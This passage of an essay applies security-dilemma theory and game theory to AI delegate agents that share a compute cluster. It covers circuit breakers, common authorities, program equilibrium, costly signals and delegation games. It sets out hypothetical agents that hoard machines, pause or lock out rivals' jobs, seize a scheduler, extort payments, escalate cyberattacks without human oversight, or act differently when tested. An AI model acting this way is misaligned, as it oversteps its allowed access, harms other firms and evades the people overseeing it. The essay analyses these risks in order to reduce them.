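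An automatic pause can help even when no person could respond in time. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute collapse of the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion. According to the regulators who investigated it, the price of a central futures contract began to steady after an exchange's safeguard halted trading in it for five seconds. SIPRI notes that AI companies already use similar "circuit breakers", which call in a person when an agent's behaviour crosses a threshold. On the cluster, the operator could automatically suspend all pauses and lockouts for an hour once two delegates had used them against each other, which would give the managers time to talk.

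Consultation also does little to stop a build-up if the managers don't realise their own reserve is one reason the other firms keep theirs.

A delegate that has to ask before using force is less threatening to others, since they don't need to fear a sudden strike from it. But the rule leaves its own firm more exposed if the other delegates don't have to ask. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep humans in the loop, so firms may drop the rule unless somebody imposes it on all of them.

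### Living under a common authority

Jervis begins his article on the security dilemma with the lack of an international sovereign, which makes things difficult even for states satisfied with what they have. Ten firms sharing a cluster do have something like a sovereign in the operator, who can set quotas, withdraw permissions and expel a firm. The firms also have contracts, and a court can make one firm pay for the damage its delegate does to another.

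This could remove much of the reason for private reserves. The operator could keep the 200 free machines as a common reserve and promise them to whichever firms are having a bad day. If firms' bad days are independent, the common reserve fails only about once in 19 years, as calculated earlier. The same 200 machines would protect only five firms if they were held as private reserves.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose a more formal authority for AI agents. Their "governance graph" specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. On the cluster, it might let each delegate hold ten spare machines, make every booking visible, charge steeply for an eleventh machine and name the person who hears complaints. They worry mainly about agents that develop their own goals, and doubt that training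 and prompts can reliably restrain such agents. The graph's rules might work better on loyal delegates, which may only need to know that their neighbours face the same limits.

An authority isn't necessarily neutral, though. An operator that charges a fee for each reserved machine earns more when everyone hoards machines out of fear, even though it is supposed to relieve that fear. The firms would need some way to hold it to account.

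Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, describes what can happen when a common authority disappears. As the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, groups that had lived under one state suddenly became responsible for their own security. Each had to decide whether its neighbours were a threat, whether the threat would grow and whether to act at once.

The groups judged each other by how they had behaved the last time nobody restrained them. But the old regimes had suppressed or manipulated that history, and families had passed on exaggerated versions of it, so each group tended to assume the worst. The old state's weapons and money were also unevenly spread across its territory, so even a small arms depot was worth seizing before a neighbour did. Groups that organised faster had a temporary advantage and a reason to use it while it lasted. Posen concludes that very dangerous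 situations can arise with very little nationalist agitation.

Suppose the cluster's operator goes bankrupt and its staff leave, but the machines keep running and the delegates keep their permissions. Whichever delegate controls the scheduler is like a group that has inherited the weapons depot. The others have reason to take that control from it, and it has reason to use its advantage before they can. The delegates have an exact record of who paused whose jobs, which is more reliable than oral history. But the record covers only their behavior under an operator's supervision, and some of the firms may have changed models since.

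Posen also criticises the United Nations for usually arranging a ceasefire after the fighting has started, which protects the gains of whichever side has been winning and so rewards an early attack. An operator would make the same mistake if it ended a fight between delegates by freezing every booking as it stood. It should restore the bookings from before the fight, so that a delegate gains nothing by grabbing first.

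Most commercial delegates are unlikely to face a complete collapse of authority, because their firms will still have contracts and courts, even if a court takes months to decide. Gaps between authorities are more likely. Two delegates may work on different platforms, where neither operator can restrain both, or for firms in countries that don't enforce each other's judgments.

The comparison with states is exact when the agents' principals are states, because no operator stands above them. A 2025 SIPRI essay describes a hypothetical case in which two states each deploy AI agents for cyber operations. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks give it better access, and the defending agent learns that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. Without human oversight, the two could drift into a series of escalating cyberattacks. The essay suggests neutral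 test environments where agents from different companies could interact, since no framework at the time required or enabled companies to test their agents together.

### Reading each other's programs

AI agents without a common authority may still be able to make agreements that governments can't, because one program can read another. Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed such programs in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where each player in a game submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move on the player's behalf.

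Tennenholtz's basic program, described earlier, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each firm gets 3 if both delegates hold back and 1 if both hoard. If only one delegate hoards, its firm gets 4 and the other firm gets nothing. If both firms submit the program, each gets 3, even though they play only once and nobody enforces a contract.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) offers a less brittle design. With a small probability, say 5 percent, the program holds back. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain holds back, so all the others do too. Against a program that always hoards, this one holds back only 5 percent of the time. The hoarder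 gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, far less than the 3 it could have had by holding back.

Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain not only equal cooperation but any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in this game. For example, one firm could submit a program that hoards a third of the time and requires the other delegate to always hold back. That firm would get about 3.33 and the other 2. The second firm would do better to accept than to end up with 1, but it might instead submit an equally demanding program, and then both would hoard. So the ability to commit doesn't determine which agreement the firms will reach, and it gives each a reason to commit first.

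The larger practical problem is proving which program is running. A firm could show its neighbours a harmless program and then run a different one. The operator could solve this by running both programs itself, but then the firms would again depend on an authority. Some chips can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, so a neighbour could check without trusting the firm. But the statement covers only that machine, so it doesn't prove that the firm has no second delegate elsewhere.

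A delegate that runs on a language model is also much harder to read than a few lines of code. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters and on instructions that the firm may want to keep secret. Even a neighbour that could see both couldn't reliably work out what the delegate would do at the end of the quarter. Running a copy in a simulated crisis would help, unless it behaved differently there than in a real one.

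A small program that sits between the delegate and the cluster would be easier to inspect than the delegate's model. If that program blocks every request to pause another firm's job, this modest commitment removes the most serious threat without requiring other firms on the cluster to understand the model.

Governments are rarely this open when they most need to be. In later work on offence and defence, Van Evera argues that states negotiate less readily and keep their policies more secret when attackers have the advantage. Firms might do the same, since disclosing a delegate's program would reveal when it won't retaliate as well as when it will.

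### Signals that cost something

States that can't inspect each other can try to show peaceful intent by giving something up. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) develops this idea. A concession is reassuring if a peaceful state would be willing to make it but an aggressive state hoping to exploit the other side's trust would not. Kydd applies this to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made large concessions, including a unilateral cut of half a million troops.

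Suppose that a delegate can give up its permission to pause other firms' jobs, and that its neighbours' trust would then be worth 4 to it. A peaceful delegate loses 2 by giving up the permission, because stalled jobs will delay it more often. A delegate that plans to use the permission for a lockout loses 6. Only the peaceful delegate will give it up, so neighbours can infer that a delegate that does so is peaceful. If the losses were 1 and 3 instead, both kinds of delegate would give it up, and a neighbour that had thought the delegate 70 percent likely to be peaceful should keep the same estimate.

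Costly signals may be weaker between delegates than between states. A government that disbands divisions needs a long time to rebuild them, while a delegate that gives up a permission can ask for it back the next morning. The operator could make the signal more convincing by refusing to restore the permission until the end of the quarter. If a neighbour can check a delegate's permissions directly and knows that they can't change, no costly signal is needed.

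### Delegates that can afford to lose

Posen notes that realist theory makes security the first concern of states, and that this could change only if they didn't care about surviving as independent entities. A delegate doesn't have to care about its own survival. Its firm can shut it down, replace it with another model and lose perhaps a morning's work. Developers could therefore build delegates that would rather lose access than take it from someone else, and that report a lockout to a manager instead of retaliating, even though a state that followed such a policy might cease to exist.

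A delegate that doesn't mind being shut down has one less reason to fear an attack, but an attack could still damage its firm's interests. The delegate may care a great deal about protecting payroll, for example, because the firm needs it. Restraint is safest when the firm can recover what it loses, and a firm that can't recover its losses may not want a restrained delegate.

Even a firm that could recover might prefer a tougher delegate if that delegate would earn it more. Schelling observed that a bargainer can gain by handing the negotiation to an agent with different incentives or with instructions that are hard to change. For example, an insurance company's threat to sue over an accident is more credible than the driver's own threat, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

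The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd worked out a commercial version in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). Suppose two companies sell the same product. The price starts at 30 above the cost of a unit and falls by 1 for every unit either company makes. Each owner decides whether to pay the manager for profit alone or partly for sales. Paying partly for sales makes the manager produce more. The other company's manager can see how the first is paid and responds.

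| How the owners pay their managers | First company's profit | Second company's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both for profit alone | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first partly for sales | 112.5 | 56.25 |
| Both partly for sales | 72 | 72 |

The first owner gains because the second manager responds to an aggressive rival by cutting production from 10 units to 7.5. But each owner has the same reason to hire an aggressive manager, and if both do, both are worse off. If the companies instead compete by setting prices for similar but not identical products, owners do better with managers who are less aggressive than they are.

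Jackson and Morelli find a similar temptation when countries choose their leaders. In their example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A leader with a bias of 3 will attack unless the other country pays 10. An unbiased leader there will pay, since a war would cost that country 10 on average.

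| Leaders | Result | First country | Second country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both unbiased | Peace without payment | 0 | 0 |
| First has a bias of 3, second unbiased | Second pays for peace | +10 | −10 |
| Both have a bias of 3 | War | −10 on average | −10 on average |

Jackson and Morelli expect one country to choose a tough leader and the other a fair one, so there is a payment but no war. But war can occur if countries have to choose their leaders before they know what will be at stake. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the winner of a war would take 60 instead of 40. In that case the tough leader would demand about 16.7, which is more than a war would cost the other country, and the two would fight. A leader with a bias of 2 would always get a deal, but usually for only 5. The tough leader is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average, and the moderate one 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10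 = 5.5. So even citizens who see no value in war itself do better to choose the tough leader, who will fight one time in ten.

*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends this model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. It finds that a country able to select its leader will always select one biased towards war, and that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay. A firm with a tough delegate might therefore collect concessions for months and conclude that the strategy is safe.

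A delegate's willingness to fight over 40 machines helps its firm only if the neighbours know about it. Inspecting each other's delegates helps peaceful firms reassure their neighbours, but it therefore also helps a firm that wants to prove its delegate won't back down.

An operator could deal with this by setting a minimum standard of restraint for every delegate on the cluster, such as a ban on lockouts, and expelling firms that break it. Firms might welcome the standard for the same reason the two owners would welcome a rule against paying managers for sales. Between platforms or governments, there may be no one who can impose such a standard.

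### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) divides these problems into failures of control, where an agent doesn't act as its own principal would wish, and failures of cooperation, where the agents may serve their principals well but work badly together. Either kind can result from conflicting preferences or a lack of ability.

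In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the beachfront road gets 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they instead took different roads and alternated, each could average 4 in the long run. If the passengers want what the cars want, control is perfect and the whole loss comes from poor cooperation. If a passenger would have preferred the beachfront road, control has failed too.

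Sourbut and colleagues prove that even under perfect control, where each agent shares its principal's preferences and makes no mistakes, a game's only equilibrium can waste nearly everything the principals could have gained. In one such game, two firms each get 100 if their delegates both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one delegate defects, its firm gets 101 and the other gets nothing. Both delegates therefore defect, and each firm gets 99 less than under cooperation, which is 98 percent of the difference between its best and worst results.

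If a delegate on the cluster books a reserve its managers wouldn't want, control has failed, and asking the managers would help. If each firm would want a reserve but all ten are worse off when they all have one, cooperation has failed, and asking each manager separately would change nothing. A firm that deliberately chooses a tough delegate also has perfect control over it. Sourbut and colleagues don't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, which is where the temptation to choose tough ones arises.

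Sourbut and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the principals can fall short of their best total result. The limit tightens as agents share more of their principals' preferences, make fewer mistakes and cooperate better. In simulated games with about ten possible outcomes, the principals did better as each of these improved. Alignment mattered more than ability in those games, but Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

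Even perfect control and cooperation don't guarantee the best total outcome for the principals, because delegates may measure their firms' interests on different scales. If one delegate treats a late job as a catastrophe and another treats it as a nuisance, an agreement meant to be fair to both will favour the first delegate's firm, even if the delay would hurt both firms equally. A firm could exploit this by making its delegate exaggerate.

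### What if bargaining were cheap?

Sébastien Krier gives an optimistic account of delegates in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle many conflicts by private bargains if their rights are clear and bargaining takes no time or money. In practice it takes a great deal of time, so people put up with the noise next door or ask the government for a rule. Krier argues that AI agents could save enough time and money for people to settle far more of these conflicts themselves.

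Suppose a firm would pay 80 to use a neighbour's reserved machines tonight, and the neighbour would accept 50. The trade would create a gain of 30. It won't happen if two managers have to spend 100 worth of their time arranging it, but it will if their delegates can arrange it for almost nothing. A firm that can count on such trades needs a smaller reserve of its own, so bargaining through delegates could stop a build-up before it starts.

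It could also make hoarding more attractive, since a delegate that can rent out spare machines has a reason to corner the supply. Jackson and Morelli raise a related problem. Without payments between countries, citizens do best with an unbiased leader, but the prospect of extracting payments makes a tough leader attractive. They conclude that payments and enforceable treaties may indirectly cause war. Easy bargaining between delegates would make such payments routine.

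Both effects are possible, and the rules probably determine which one dominates. Trade in machines that a firm has paid for and could use itself creates little danger. A delegate that demands payment for not pausing somebody's jobs is committing extortion, and an operator should refuse to enforce such deals. Coase's argument also assumes that everyone knows who has which rights, so even easy bargaining mostly depends on a common authority rather than replacing one. Easy bargaining also can't make a promise binding after the balance of power has shifted.

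Hammond and colleagues recommend that developers test how agents cooperate with each other and study how well such tests match real deployments. They also call for secure protocols that let agents trust each other, and for applying lessons from financial markets and other settings where regulators already supervise many interacting systems.

Proposed remedies for problems of commitment and trust include both greater transparency between agents and limits on agents' power to commit themselves. These can conflict. Program equilibrium works because a delegate can bind itself to a rule, but the same ability lets it make a threat that it can't withdraw, perhaps based on a mistake. An operator could allow delegates to bind themselves to restraint but not to retaliation. That would rule out Tennenholtz's program, which secures cooperation only because it is certain to hoard against anyone who doesn't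 cooperate. A promise never to pause another firm's job needs no such threat, and most of the firms' managers could probably agree to it.
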